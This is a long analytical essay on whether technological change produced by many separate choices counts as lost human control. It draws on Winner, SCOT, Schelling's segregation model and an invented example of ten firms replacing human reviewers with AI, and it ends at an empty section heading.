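# Structure, agency and control: whether collective outcomes nobody chose count as lost control

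## The constructivist argument and the claim it is meant to answer

Historians and sociologists of technology have shown in many cases that people's choices shape the machines they live with. Engineers prefer one design to another, customers buy or refuse, governments set standards, and at each point somebody could have acted differently. Many writers offer this finding as an answer to the claim that technological change as a whole can lead a society to results that nobody in it chose. Whether it answers that claim depends on exactly what the finding and the claim mean, and on what control means when very many people affect the outcome.

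Agency is a person's or group's capacity to act, and to have acted differently. Structure is the rules, resources and positions that people find in place and that limit or enable what they can do. A shopkeeper who sets her prices exercises agency. The tax code, her rent and her customers' habits are structure for her, although other people's actions produced all of them. In technology studies, constructivism is the view that the form and use of a technology result from the choices and interpretations of social groups. Technological determinism is a family of views that stress how far technological change escapes human choice and shapes society, and its strong form leaves choice no role.

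### The claim that societies drift

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) gave one of the fullest statements of the second claim. He began with the strongest form of determinism, which in his account rests on two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Very few thinkers have been willing to assert both, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and held that technology determines the form of the whole.

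Winner reported two standard objections to this doctrine. The first is that no social scientist can isolate technology as the primary cause, because climate, population, religion, markets and political structure all act at the same time and also shape the tools. Japanese tools, for example, differ from Italian tools that do nearly the same job. The second is that the doctrine offends people's sense that they choose. One historian wrote that a new device opens a door but compels nobody to walk through it.

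Marx had pointed out that each generation inherits its means of production and is not free to choose them. Winner therefore asked how often people face anything that deserves to be called a choice. Inventors do choose among designs, and the shipowner Aristotle Onassis did decide to build a fleet of supertankers. But when a badly built tanker breaks up on the shoals and its oil covers the beaches, the wreck follows decades of technical and social change. Winner doubted that it makes sense to say that "we" chose the ships, the form of the corporation, the conditions under which the ships sail and the wreck. He saw instead a long series of partial adaptations "adding up to results that no one 'chose' or 'controlled.'" Such a result is an aggregate outcome, which arises from many separate actions at the level of a market, profession, country or the world.

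His most detailed case comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher began to use a snowmobile for fishing trips. The herders soon adopted snowmobiles because they made it possible to do the annual roundup in a single operation. They gave up winter herding, which had kept people and animals in close contact, and tame reindeer became wild again. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost cash to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and leave herding. According to Winner, a highly egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical.

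The Skolts chose the snowmobile freely and for a good reason, and it did what they wanted, but they did not choose its other consequences. Pelto thought that neither a determinist model nor a purely cultural one could explain what he had seen, since differences between individuals affected who ended up better off. This makes the case more useful to Winner, because human agency is clearly visible in it.

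Winner calls the general pattern technological drift. People develop many technologies, each for a narrow range of reasons, and these interact in ways that no person or institution anticipates. A society can then go adrift on unintended consequences, meaning results that the people who produced them were not aiming at, whether or not they foresaw them. These include consequences that nobody could have foreseen and others, such as the rising noise of cities, that people could easily have foreseen and limited but did not. Winner's explanation is that modern societies have come to expect technology to do more than its makers intend. They welcome the surplus as progress and seldom plan against the harmful part of it. He calls this "a voluntary determinism". It does not depend on any inner law of machines, and it is compatible with free choice at every step.

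Some AI researchers now make a similar claim. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover.

### How social groups settle a design

The best-known constructivist alternative to determinism began with *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), in which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker applied a method from the sociology of science to technology. David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs symmetrically, using the same kinds of cause to explain the belief in X-rays, which exist, and the belief in N-rays, which do not. Under the same rule, a historian cannot explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because people at the time often disagreed about whether it worked.

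Pinch and Bijker also rejected the old view that science makes discoveries and technology applies them. Two American studies had tried to measure how much basic science contributes to technology. Project Hindsight, which the Defense Department funded, found that most technological growth came from mission-oriented projects and engineering. Project TRACES, which the National Science Foundation funded in response, found that most of it came from basic research. Pinch and Bijker concluded that such researchers had asked the wrong question, because they had treated science and technology as two well-defined blocks when both are products of varied social circumstances.

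Scholars call the resulting approach the social construction of technology, or SCOT. Klein and Kleinman's (2002) *The Social Construction of Technology* summarizes it in four components, and Pinch and Bijker's own example, the bicycle, illustrates each.

The constructivist argument starts with interpretive flexibility. The technical facts allow more than one workable design, and people can see the same object as different things, so a design process can end differently in different social circumstances. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s put its rider on top of a very large front wheel. Athletic young men saw a "macho" machine, attractive partly because it took nerve to ride, while women and older men saw a dangerous one. As Rosen explains the idea in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, these were different artefacts in what they meant to potential users. A maker who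 listened to the young men would work on the bicycle's speed instead of bringing the rider closer to the ground, as the women and older men needed.

The people who share one such interpretation form a relevant social group. They need not belong to the same organisation, or even know each other. Prell (2009), in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, describes how researchers find these groups. The researchers interview a few people with an obvious connection to the technology, ask them who else matters, interview those people in turn, and stop when they hear no new names. For the bicycle, the sporting riders were one group, and the women and older men who wanted a safe machine formed others. The number of groups depends on the researcher. Pinch and Bijker's first account centred on two groups of potential riders. Bijker's later account, in a 1995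 book, gave manufacturers a larger part and added Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender.

Disagreement between groups ends in closure, and the artefact stabilises as one meaning takes hold within each group. Prell notes that a practical sign of stabilisation is that people use simpler names for the artefact over time. Pinch and Bijker describe two ways of reaching closure. In rhetorical closure, somebody declares the problem solved and the groups come to see it as solved, as when makers advertised the safety features of their improved bicycles. The other way is to redefine the problem, and the standard example is the air tyre. The lecture notes *The Social Construction* explain that Dunlop thought of the air tyre as the best cure for vibration. Few people liked it because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sport cyclists did not care about vibration. When air tyres turned out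 to make bicycles faster, sport cyclists had a reason to want them, and closure came because the tyre now solved the problem of speed rather than vibration.

By 1898, at the end of a nineteen-year process, everybody took the main features of the safety bicycle for granted: low wheels, a chain driving the rear wheel, a diamond frame and air tyres. Constructivists say that nobody during those years was aiming at a target that all the groups had agreed on, so we get the history backwards if we look back on the earlier machines as failed attempts at the safety bicycle.

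The tyre also shows a limit of the symmetry rule. Air tyres won over the sport cyclists because the tyres actually made them faster, and a history that the rule bars from mentioning this has trouble explaining why the cyclists changed their minds. The philosopher Philip Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, distinguishes strong from mild constructivism. Strong constructivists, among whom he counts Pinch and Bijker, attribute no properties or effects to technologies themselves. The reply to Winner needs only mild constructivism, which accepts that artefacts have properties and effects and studies how social factors shape them.

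The fourth component is the wider social and political context in which groups meet. Pinch and Bijker gave it a minor part in 1984, and Klein and Kleinman fill it in from John Woodforde's history of the bicycle. Money and custom had much to do with whose interpretation of the bicycle counted. The first buyers were young men with money, and wealthy enthusiasts gave makers room to experiment. Labourers could not afford some of the earliest machines, so their wishes could not influence early design. Late Victorian norms discouraged women from adopting the high-wheeler's "masculine and revealing" posture, and the manufacturers had grown up with the same norms as everybody else. Once coroners, magistrates and police officials rode bicycles in significant numbers, the highway authorities felt they had to listen to complaints about the roads.

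### From one bicycle to technological change as a whole

As a reply to Winner, the constructivist argument runs like this:

1. Each design could have been different. The technical facts left other workable designs open.
2. The choices and interpretations of social groups settled which design won.
3. So technologies do not follow an inner logic of their own, and determinism in its strong form is false.
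4. Technological change as a whole consists of the development and use of particular technologies.
5. So people's choices shape technological change as a whole.
6. So people control technological change.

Pinch and Bijker argue for the first three steps. The others come from readers who want reassurance about technology in general. Winner was already encountering this kind of reassurance in 1977, when writers promised that technological man would be "his own master". The rest of this report tests step 6.

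The early steps of the argument are well supported. Brey, writing about a decade after the approach became popular, counted dozens of books and hundreds of articles, most of them case studies. Besides the bicycle, they cover Bakelite, fluorescent lighting, steel, ultracentrifuges and the negotiations over how to define a missile's accuracy. Nobody has shown that every design in history was open in this way, and a critic could fairly ask whether researchers pick the cases where it was. Still, strong determinism is such a general thesis that a moderate number of good counterexamples is enough to refute it.

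Sinking it does little to Winner, though. According to Brey, constructivists criticised philosophical studies such as *Autonomous Technology* for presupposing a determinist picture of technological change that the evidence does not bear out. Yet the claim about drift does not need the strong thesis. Winner can accept steps 1 to 5 as they stand and point to the Skolts, whose choices shaped everything that happened to them. What he denies is that their choices amounted to control over it, and no study of how groups settle on a design has shown otherwise. (The political scientist Allan Dafoe has since defended some determinist claims on a different ground, that competition limits which choices survive.)

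The move from step 5 to step 6 is easy to miss because "people" seems to mean the same in both. In step 5 it can mean different people at different times, each making some difference to some part. In step 6 it seems to mean people who control the whole. But somebody can have chosen each part without anybody having chosen the whole. Similarly, everyone in a crowd can be walking somewhere without the crowd having a destination. Prell takes the message of SCOT to be that technologies are pliant, are not autonomous, and do not result from careful, rational planning. The denial of autonomy supports step 5, while the denial of planning, if anything, counts against step 6.

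Constructivists have a practical reason to resist talk of drift. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe it does, and their belief has real consequences. A minister who thinks a development is inevitable, for example, will not try to stop it. This is a good reason to state the claim about drift carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

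### Consequences, and the people who were not there

Winner answered the constructivists in 1993 in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. A "black box" is a device that people use without looking inside, and SCOT scholars had promised to open it. Winner found the opened box "still a remarkably hollow one", according to AcaWiki's summary of the article. He credited constructivists with bringing empirical rigour to the subject and questioning the sharp line between the social and the technical. According to Brey, he also made four complaints. Constructivists study how innovations come about but disregard their later effects on people. They recognise the groups that helped construct a technology but overlook those that felt its effects and had no say. They ignore deeper cultural, intellectual or social origins of the choices they describe. And they decline to judge whether any of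 it was good or bad.

The complaint about consequences bears most directly on step 6. A history of the snowmobile modeled on that of the bicycle would follow manufacturers and riders until they had settled on a machine. Even an excellent history of this kind could end before the first Skolt family sold its reindeer. The outcomes that worry Winner come after closure, when many people use a stable design alongside many other stable designs.

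Winner's complaint about missing groups connects with his 1977 argument against the American theory of pluralism. Pluralists suppose that people perceive their interests, organise around them, and bargain with other organised interests. Winner objected that the effects of a new technology often arrive before the people they will harm know they have an interest at stake. By the time these people organise, they can only ask for compensation. He called this the politics of "barndoor closure", after the farmer who shuts the door once the horses have gone. SCOT has the same weakness, because a relevant social group must already share an interpretation of the artefact. The herders who would lose their living had no reason, in the first winter, to interpret the snowmobile as a threat. They did not know that its design concerned them, though nobody had shut them out of the process.

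Winner accepted that technology has social origins. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) had said that anyone who fails to recognise how social and economic forces shape technologies has not got very far. He called the emphasis on social context "the social determination of technology" and welcomed it as an antidote to naive determinism. He worried that people who take it literally will think they have explained everything important once they have found the power holders behind a technology, and will conclude that the technical things themselves do not matter.

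Mark Elam replied to the 1993 article a year later, in *Anti Anticonstructivism or Laying the Fears of a Langdon Winner to Rest*. The title plays on a lecture by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who had called himself an "anti anti-relativist". Geertz wanted to dispel fears about relativism and did not think that doing so committed him to it. A defence of this kind addresses the fears about constructivism, so it can reject the idea that constructivism leads to moral indifference without claiming that constructivists have covered everything worth studying. If that is right, Winner's fourth complaint loses much of its force. A sociologist who reports how a design won, without giving her opinion of it, has not thereby approved of the result. The first two complaints are unaffected, since they are about evidence that nobody had collected.

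Brey defends the constructivists on different grounds. He argues that most of Winner's complaints concern the approach's narrow scope and do not undermine its method. If constructivists aim to explain technical change and can do so without studying its consequences, they can legitimately leave those consequences out. Only the third complaint, about deeper origins, questions whether the explanations are adequate on their own terms. Brey adds that some constructivists seem to have taken the criticism seriously, and that more of their studies now consider social consequences, though these are still not a main concern.

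This seems a fair defence of the research programme, though it is much less help to someone who wants to use the programme against Winner. A sociologist may reasonably study only how designs arise, but she cannot then cite her results as evidence about where technological change as a whole is heading or who is in charge of it.

### Why one group wins

Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman ask whether SCOT explains what it sets out to explain, leaving the consequences aside. They find that Bijker, in his accounts of the bicycle, Bakelite and lighting, repeatedly reports that a group or an artefact succeeded without ever specifying what caused the success. Attributing closure to consensus leaves unexplained how the consensus formed and why some groups' meanings counted for more than others'.

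They trace the problem to a picture of society as a set of groups that are implicitly equal and all present. The interviewing method reinforces this picture, because a researcher who goes from name to name will reach the people whom participants think of but may never learn of a group that some rule or cost kept away. That group's absence can matter a great deal to the final design.

They propose adding structure, which they define as formal and informal "rules of play" that distribute resources and capacities and so open or close opportunities to people depending on their position. They admit that people made these rules, but at any given moment the rules are external to the people who have to act under them. One can therefore ask, for a particular decision, who had access to the forum where it was made, who depended on whom, and who had the money to hold out.

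Their best example is the fluorescent lamp, which Bijker had studied himself. American lamp manufacturers and electricity producers negotiated over two designs. A high-efficiency lamp would have let customers buy less electricity. The two industries settled on a high-intensity lamp, which would keep up sales of both bulbs and power. Bijker mentions in passing that the public was not informed. He also quotes the lamp makers' reason for giving way to the utilities, which was that they knew they could not promote any kind of lighting without them. For Klein and Kleinman, these two remarks contain most of the explanation. Millions of customers could not organise as easily as a few large firms, and they took no part in the negotiations, in which the lamp makers depended on the utilities.

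The lamp fits steps 1 and 2, because there was another workable design and social groups made the choice. The firms controlled the outcome in a plain sense, since they wanted a certain lamp and got it, but the public did not. Nobody was steering the outcome in Winner's example of the Skolts, whereas a few people steered this one against the interests of many others.

Bijker had anticipated part of this problem in his 1995 book, which added a fifth concept to SCOT, the technological frame. A frame consists of the goals, key problems, theories, rules of thumb, testing procedures and model artefacts that members of a group share and that guide how they think about a technology. It resembles what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm. The concept is meant to account for structure without treating people as wholly controlled by it. Bijker writes that within a frame "not everything is possible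 anymore", but the remaining possibilities are relatively clear and available to every member of the group. A frame both restricts and equips people. It also grows out of their dealings with one another, so constructivists need not bring in a structure from outside.

Klein and Kleinman call this an important first step but find it too vague to determine who wins. Bijker says that frames exist between the people who interact and are not features of systems or institutions. But engineers' ideas of a good lamp, or of a proper posture for a lady, draw on values established in the wider society long before any given project. Late in the book, Bijker ties power to the frame, but he does not say how a patent, for example, strengthens the firm that holds it.

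Prell applied the concept to Connected Kids, an information system about youth services in Troy, New York. She followed the project from 2000 to 2003 and interviewed 37 people involved in it. The city had closed its Youth Bureau, and a city official asked two professors at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute whether an online system could take over some of the coordination. The professors had research interests in the area, but neither had built such a system. They agreed to lead the project and began writing grant applications with the official. One foundation wanted to see a prototype before funding it. The networking company 3Com asked applicants to name a community need that its equipment would serve, and the project changed its name from Youth Online to Connected Kids to emphasize networking. In 2001 the National Science Foundation awarded it $900,000 over three years.

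SCOT described much of this well. Prell could identify the groups and watch the meaning of the system settle as each funder made its demands. The technological frame was less useful to her because it includes nearly everything: values, tools, goals, strategies and the situations of the people involved. That breadth could hide the most obvious force at work, which was access to resources. Prell noticed this because she followed Bijker's advice to listen to the participants, who kept talking about resources. Those who could get them took the lead and set the project's direction. The case shows that a researcher can use the frame as intended and still need a separate account of power, though one small project in one city cannot show that resources usually decide such things.

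In a 1996 review, Pinch largely conceded that SCOT had neglected social structure and power, writing that critics who fault it for this "have a point". He attributed the neglect to the early studies, which stayed close to the design stage, and not to the approach itself. He may well be right, and a constructivist who takes structure and power into account can keep the first five steps of the argument unchanged, since choices made under unequal conditions are still choices. The difficulty is with the word "people" in the sixth step. In Troy it would have to cover the professors, the funders, the youth organisations and the children, who did not all have the same influence over what Connected Kids became.

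## How separate choices produce outcomes no one intended

Philosophers and economists had discussed cases like the Skolt herders' for two centuries before Winner. They agreed that many people, each acting for their own reasons, can bring about a result that none of them had in mind. They disagreed about whether such results tend to be good, and they seldom distinguished the different meanings of "nobody chose it".

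### From Ferguson to Sartre

The best-known phrase for such outcomes comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He was attacking the habit of crediting a whole constitution to one founder, such as Romulus at Rome or Lycurgus at Sparta. Ferguson thought it more likely that such men had led people who already leaned towards the same institutions, and that later generations credited them with practices already in use. He also pointed out that a person with a plan for everybody else is opposed by everyone who has a plan of their own.

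Ferguson's examples include bad outcomes as well as good ones. The first man to claim a field for himself and his heirs laid the foundation of civil law without realizing it. The first man to follow a leader also did not see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy people would use to take his possessions and arrogant people would use to demand his service.

More than a century later, Friedrich Engels explained how this happens in a letter to Joseph Bloch, included in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*. He used the parallelogram of forces from mechanics. If two people pull a sledge in different directions, it moves along a line between them, and the same construction works for any number of people. Engels argued that in history everyone else obstructs what each person wills, and "what emerges is something that no one willed". He added that the separate wills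 still count, since each contributes to the result.

The economist Friedrich Hayek used Ferguson's phrase as the title of an essay first published in 1967. In its Spanish edition, *Los resultados de la acción del hombre* (2016), Hayek blames the ancient Greeks for dividing everything into the natural and the artificial. "Natural" can mean independent of human action or independent of human design. A language depends on what people do but not on anyone's plan, so it is artificial by the first meaning and natural by the second. Hayek wanted a category between the two, and he thought the job of social theory was to explain what falls into it.

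Hayek's examples are mostly things people would be sorry to lose. *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981 edition) lists language, morals, law, writing and money, and gives most space to the market. Hayek also describes how a footpath forms in wild country, in a passage quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Understanding Spontaneous Order*. Each walker looks for the best way through, and each crossing makes the ground a little easier for the next person, until people use a few clear tracks that nobody laid out.

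Hayek did not hold that every such order is good. He thought that most people's preference for more income for the same effort is enough to produce some kind of order, but that a beneficial one also requires people to follow rules of morals and law. By shaping those rules, a legislature can influence the general character of the order but not its details, much as a chemist can create the conditions for a crystal to form without placing each molecule. Hayek had confidence in institutions that have lasted because he also thought that more effective institutions displace less effective ones over time.

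In his *Critique of Dialectical Reason*, Jean-Paul Sartre uses the term "counter-finality" for cases where people's actions work through material things such as soil or coins, combine with the actions of others, and produce the opposite of what those people wanted. The result can look as if somebody had aimed at it. *Happy Birthday*, Robert Boncardo's (2020) introduction to the book, retells two of Sartre's examples. In China in the early and middle twentieth century, farmers cut down trees to gain land for crops. The loosened soil collected in the rivers and raised the water level, and floods destroyed the farmers' crops. In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Spain, merchants brought gold from the Americas to enrich themselves and suffered an inflationary crisis. Employers cut wages decade after decade, and hunger and disease killed many workers. Wages then rose because so few workers were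 left, almost as if the workers had joined together to demand it.

Sartre also explained why people carry on. He said people act in a series when each responds to what the others can be expected to do. In Boncardo's example of inflation, someone who fears that money will lose its value raises prices or stocks up on essential goods before others can, even though this makes the inflation worse. Holding back would achieve nothing, because the others would go ahead anyway.

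Many people pursuing small aims of their own produced both the footpath and the floods, and nobody designed either. Judging whether an outcome is welcome therefore requires looking at the outcome itself, since the lack of a plan is no evidence either way.

### Five reasons people fail to anticipate

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton identified five reasons why people so often fail to foresee the results of their actions.

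1. **Ignorance.** People lack the knowledge they would need to predict the result. Sometimes nobody has it, and sometimes getting it would take more time and effort than the decision seems to deserve.
2. **Error.** They misjudge the situation or choose the wrong means. A common mistake is to assume that whatever worked before will work again.
3. **Immediate interest.** They want the first result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest".
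4. **Basic values.** They feel bound to act in a certain way whatever comes of it. Merton's example was Max Weber's account of Protestant asceticism, in which believers worked hard and spent little as a duty, and the wealth that they built up undermined the ascetic life.
5. **Self-defeating prediction.** A public forecast changes the behaviour that it describes. Merton thought this had happened to Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, because the forecast helped to spread labour organisations, which worked against it.

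At least two of these apply to the Skolts. They had no experience of what a mechanised roundup would do to a herd, and the snowmobile's immediate advantage was large and obvious.

Merton's list explains why people fail to expect some consequences of their actions, but most of it also applies to a person acting alone. A farmer alone on an island could strip the hillside out of ignorance and lose his crop. The list therefore does not explain why the combined result of many people's actions should differ from what each of them wanted, or show whether they would do better if they foresaw the consequences.

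### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, worked out a case of this kind in enough detail for a reader to repeat it at a kitchen table. He wanted to know how much separation between two groups could result from individual choices alone, with no law or organisation keeping them apart. His simplest model works as follows:

1. Seventy people stand in a line in random order. Half are stars and half are zeros.
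2. Each person's neighbourhood consists of the four nearest people on either side. Each wants at least half of these eight neighbours to be of their own kind. (People near the ends of the line have fewer neighbours, and the rule allows for this.)
3. Going from left to right, each dissatisfied person moves to the nearest point where half the neighbours are of their own kind.
4. Anyone whom these moves have made dissatisfied then gets a turn, and so on until everybody is content.

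A random line with equal numbers of two kinds of people is about evenly mixed. In Schelling's line, 26 of the 70 people were dissatisfied at the start. After one round of moves, eight others had become dissatisfied. After a second round everybody was content, and the line consisted of six solid blocks of 6 to 16 people each. On average, 81.5 per cent of a person's neighbours were now of the same kind, and 30 people had no neighbours of the other kind.

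Nobody had asked for a line this divided. If stars and zeros had alternated, exactly half of everyone's neighbors would have been of their own kind, and everyone would have been content. The line divides because one person's move gives others a reason to move, mostly in directions that increase the separation. A star who leaves a mixed area makes the stars left behind more isolated, so some of them will want to leave too. Where the star arrives, the other stars become more settled and the zeros less so.

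Schelling got the same effect in two dimensions. He scattered 138 stars and zeros at random over a board of 208 squares. A neighbourhood was now the eight surrounding squares, and everyone again wanted at least half of their neighbours to be like themselves. At the start, 53 per cent of the average zero's neighbours were zeros, and 46 per cent of the average star's were stars. By the end, those shares had risen to about 83 per cent and 80 per cent. The number with no neighbours of the other kind rose from 13 to 54. When he started from the same board but had people move in a different order, they separated even more.

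The result depends heavily on what share of their neighbours people want to be like themselves. When they wanted only about a third, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, but when they wanted half, the ratio was 4 to 1 or more. Schelling found that separation rises rapidly as the demand goes from about 35 to 50 per cent, which he attributed to three effects that reinforce one another. A higher demand makes more people dissatisfied at the start, leads each person who moves to settle among more of their own kind, and causes each move to unsettle more people who had been content.

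People in the model do not have to dislike the other group. In one version, they wanted three neighbours of their own kind and did not care who lived in the other five squares. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours still ended up alike, so an observer who saw only the finished pattern could easily conclude, wrongly, that these people were hostile to the other group.

Engels's parallelogram of forces does not explain the outcome in Schelling's model. For Engels, people fail to get what they want because others obstruct them, and the outcome is a kind of average of their wills. In Schelling's model, everyone gets what they demanded, but the outcome is far from any average of their demands. People who would all have settled for half their neighbors being like them end up with four-fifths.

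Schelling named organised discrimination and income differences as separate causes of racial segregation in the United States, and he was willing to rank the subject of his model third in importance behind them. *The Schelling Model*, an online note that first appeared in 2012, goes further and denies that the model has anything to do with how American segregation came about, though it praises the model for showing that individual actions can produce social outcomes that nobody wants. For the question in this report, the mechanism only needs to be possible.

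The people in the model consider only their present neighbours and don't anticipate what others will do next, so one might hope that such outcomes would disappear if people could foresee them.

### Ten firms that see it coming

An invented example shows why that hope can fail. Ten firms in an industry each employ people to review work before it goes to customers, and each must decide whether to replace its reviewers with AI. Replacing them saves the firm $3 million a year but costs every firm in the industry, including itself, $0.5 million a year. The reason might be that all ten recruit their senior staff from people who learned the trade as reviewers, and each replacement leaves fewer of them to hire.

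A firm ends up 2.5 better off if it replaces its reviewers, however many other firms do the same. If *m* other firms replace theirs, a firm that keeps its reviewers saves nothing and bears a cost of 0.5 for each of those replacements, which leaves it at −0.5*m*. If it replaces them, it saves 3 and bears one further cost of 0.5, which leaves it at 3 − 0.5(*m* + 1), or 2.5 − 0.5*m*.

| Other firms that replace | This firm keeps its reviewers | This firm replaces them | Gain from replacing |
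|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | −3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −2 | 2.5 |

Each firm therefore does better by replacing its reviewers, whatever it expects the others to do. If all ten follow this reasoning, each saves 3 and bears ten costs of 0.5, so it ends up at 3 − 5 = −2, compared with 0 if all ten had kept their reviewers.

None of Merton's five sources plays any part in this. Every manager can work out the table beforehand and predict the final loss exactly. The prediction does not help her, though. If she expects the other nine to replace, she can choose between −2 and −4.5, and if she expects them all to hold back, she can choose between 2.5 and 0. In either case she gains by replacing. (The example leaves out any agreement among the ten, and any competition that drives out firms with higher costs.)

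The loss comes from dividing the decision among many firms. A single owner of all ten would keep the reviewers, because each replacement saves 3 and costs the group 5. With the same savings and costs, five firms that all replaced their reviewers would each save 3, bear costs of 2.5 and end up 0.5 ahead. Six firms would break even, and seven or more would all lose. In general, with *n* firms, each firm gains by replacing its reviewers if the saving is greater than the cost to that firm alone, but they all end up worse off if they all do so and the saving is less than *n* times that cost. In an industry of ten, any saving between 0.5 and 5 has both effects.

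In real cases, a firm may not know how much its decision harms the others, and the harm may fall mostly on people outside the industry, such as the reviewers, whom the table leaves out. But in the example, the loss occurs even though the firms choose freely and no one makes a mistake or acts out of ill will.

### Four things "nobody chose it" can mean

These cases differ in ways that the phrase "nobody chose it" hides. Someone who says it about an outcome may mean any of the following:

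- **Unforeseen:** none of the people who produced it expected it.
- **Unintended:** none of them was aiming at it.
- **Unwanted:** they would have preferred a different outcome.
- **Not alterable by any one actor:** no single person or organisation could have prevented it by acting differently while the others did as they did.

Another case helps to distinguish the four. In 1996 the internet company AOL introduced a profanity filter that stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the town's name contains an obscene word. AOL neither expected nor wanted this, but one company had caused the problem and could correct it.

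| Outcome | Unforeseen | Unintended | Unwanted | Not alterable by any one actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grammar of a language | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The AOL filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Floods after the clearing of forests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sorted line of stars and zeros | Yes | Yes | Depends on what else they want | Yes |
| The ten firms' losses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
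| A landslide election victory | No | No | Not by the majority | Yes |

The entry for the stars and zeros is uncertain because the model specifies people's minimum demand for neighbours of their own kind, but no preferences beyond it. If that minimum is all they care about, they are content with the sorted line. If they also wanted some neighbours of the other kind, then thirty of the seventy failed to get any, as Schelling points out. So the online note's description of his model as a case of outcomes that nobody wants holds only if people also want neighbours of the other kind.

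The example of the ten firms shows that people can foresee an outcome without intending it. Each manager knows that the industry will lose money, but she aims only to save 3. The example also shows how to read the last column. Suppose that one firm refuses to replace its reviewers while the other nine go ahead. Each of the nine ends at −1.5 instead of −2, so the refusal makes a difference, as Engels said each will contributes to the result. But all nine still lose money, and the firm that refused ends at −4.5, so it has reduced the others' losses at its own expense without preventing them.

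The election example shows that people can choose an outcome together even when no one person could have changed it. Most voters wanted the winner and voted for her, so it would be absurd to say that nobody chose her. This fourth meaning is therefore not enough on its own to call an outcome a loss of control.

A language is the opposite kind of case. Nobody foresaw or intended its grammar, and hardly anybody minds. Unforeseen and unintended outcomes are not necessarily alarming, which is why Hayek and Sartre could describe such similar processes in such different tones. The change Winner reported among the Skolts fits all four meanings fairly well. The Skolts neither expected nor intended the consequences, and a single herder who kept to skis and sledges could hardly have stopped the change. "Unwanted" needs a qualification, because some families fared better than others.

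### When "unintended" becomes an excuse

Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, argue that people use talk of unintended consequences to avoid responsibility. They begin with a coffee shop conversation assembled from several real encounters. An enthusiast for "smart cities" explains to a feminist scholar how central control of traffic could clear the way for ambulances. She replies that the system would also allow mass surveillance and that a hacker or a breakdown could disable a whole city. She mentions the minerals and labour that go into the sensors, and asks what use it is to reach a hospital sooner if the patient then waits for hours. He answers, "There are always unintended consequences", and sits back as if that settled it.

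According to Parvin and Pollock, part of the problem is a change of word. Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, but later writers mostly replaced this with "unintended", as the policy analyst Frank de Zwart showed in 2015. The new word makes it sound as though people did not expect whatever they did not intend, which hides the consequences they expected and accepted without aiming at them. De Zwart observed that policy makers often know their decisions may do harm and go ahead anyway. Analysts who assume that policy makers were ignorant never ask why they went ahead.

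Parvin and Pollock also describe what they call the "angel trick", in which people claim authority over one small area and say that everything else is somebody else's business. The name is a counterpart to Donna Haraway's "god trick", in which people claim to see everything from no particular standpoint. The enthusiast uses the angel trick when he says that surveillance is a matter for policy and that hospitals have a separate budget. Designers tend to disclaim side effects selectively, since they seem quite ready to take credit when one turns out well.

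The inference from "we did not intend it" to "we could not have known" is bad even if only a few people make it. The argument therefore does not depend on how often people use the phrase this way, which a composite conversation cannot show.

The objection defeats "unforeseen", one of the four meanings, as a defence. The enthusiast cannot say that nobody foresaw the surveillance when someone has just told him about it, and if he had not thought of it himself, he could have found out by asking. The surveillance may still be "unintended", since he wants faster ambulances, not to spy on anyone, but that excuses very little once it no longer suggests ignorance. The objection does not affect whether an outcome is unwanted. It also does not show that any one actor could have prevented the outcome, although the angel trick is a good reason to check when somebody claims to have been powerless.

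The claim fails the check for the traffic system. A city deciding whether to buy sensors can decline, or can limit what they record, without waiting for anyone else to do the same. A manager of one of the ten firms, by contrast, is right that the industry would have lost money whatever she did, and the other nine managers are right when they say the same. But she cannot plead ignorance, and she is responsible for her own decision, which brings her firm 2.5 and costs the other nine a total of 4.5.

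## How competition limits which choices survive

In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed ten years of writing about technology and found that scholars' conclusions depended on how closely they looked. Those who took a large-scale view gave machines a causal role in history, while those who studied technology close up gave them none, and Misa thought close-up studies could not have concluded otherwise. Views also differed by discipline, with philosophers of technology the most enthusiastic determinists. Business historians stressed how technology had determined the structure of modern firms, whereas labour historians described workers who blunted, transformed or rejected the machines managers brought in.

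Either close studies miss something that exists only on a large scale, or researchers working on a large scale find it because they assume it. Misa's review cannot settle which, since its evidence is about scholars. Two decades later, in *Findings follow framings*, Misa asked what anyone can say about technological change when research methods at different scales contradict one another. He proposed that researchers work at several scales within one inquiry and plan how to move between them. A similar split has appeared over AI. According to *Technology and Society*, academic specialists describe technological change as socially shaped, while almost every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as out of control at some level.

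### What a close study can refute

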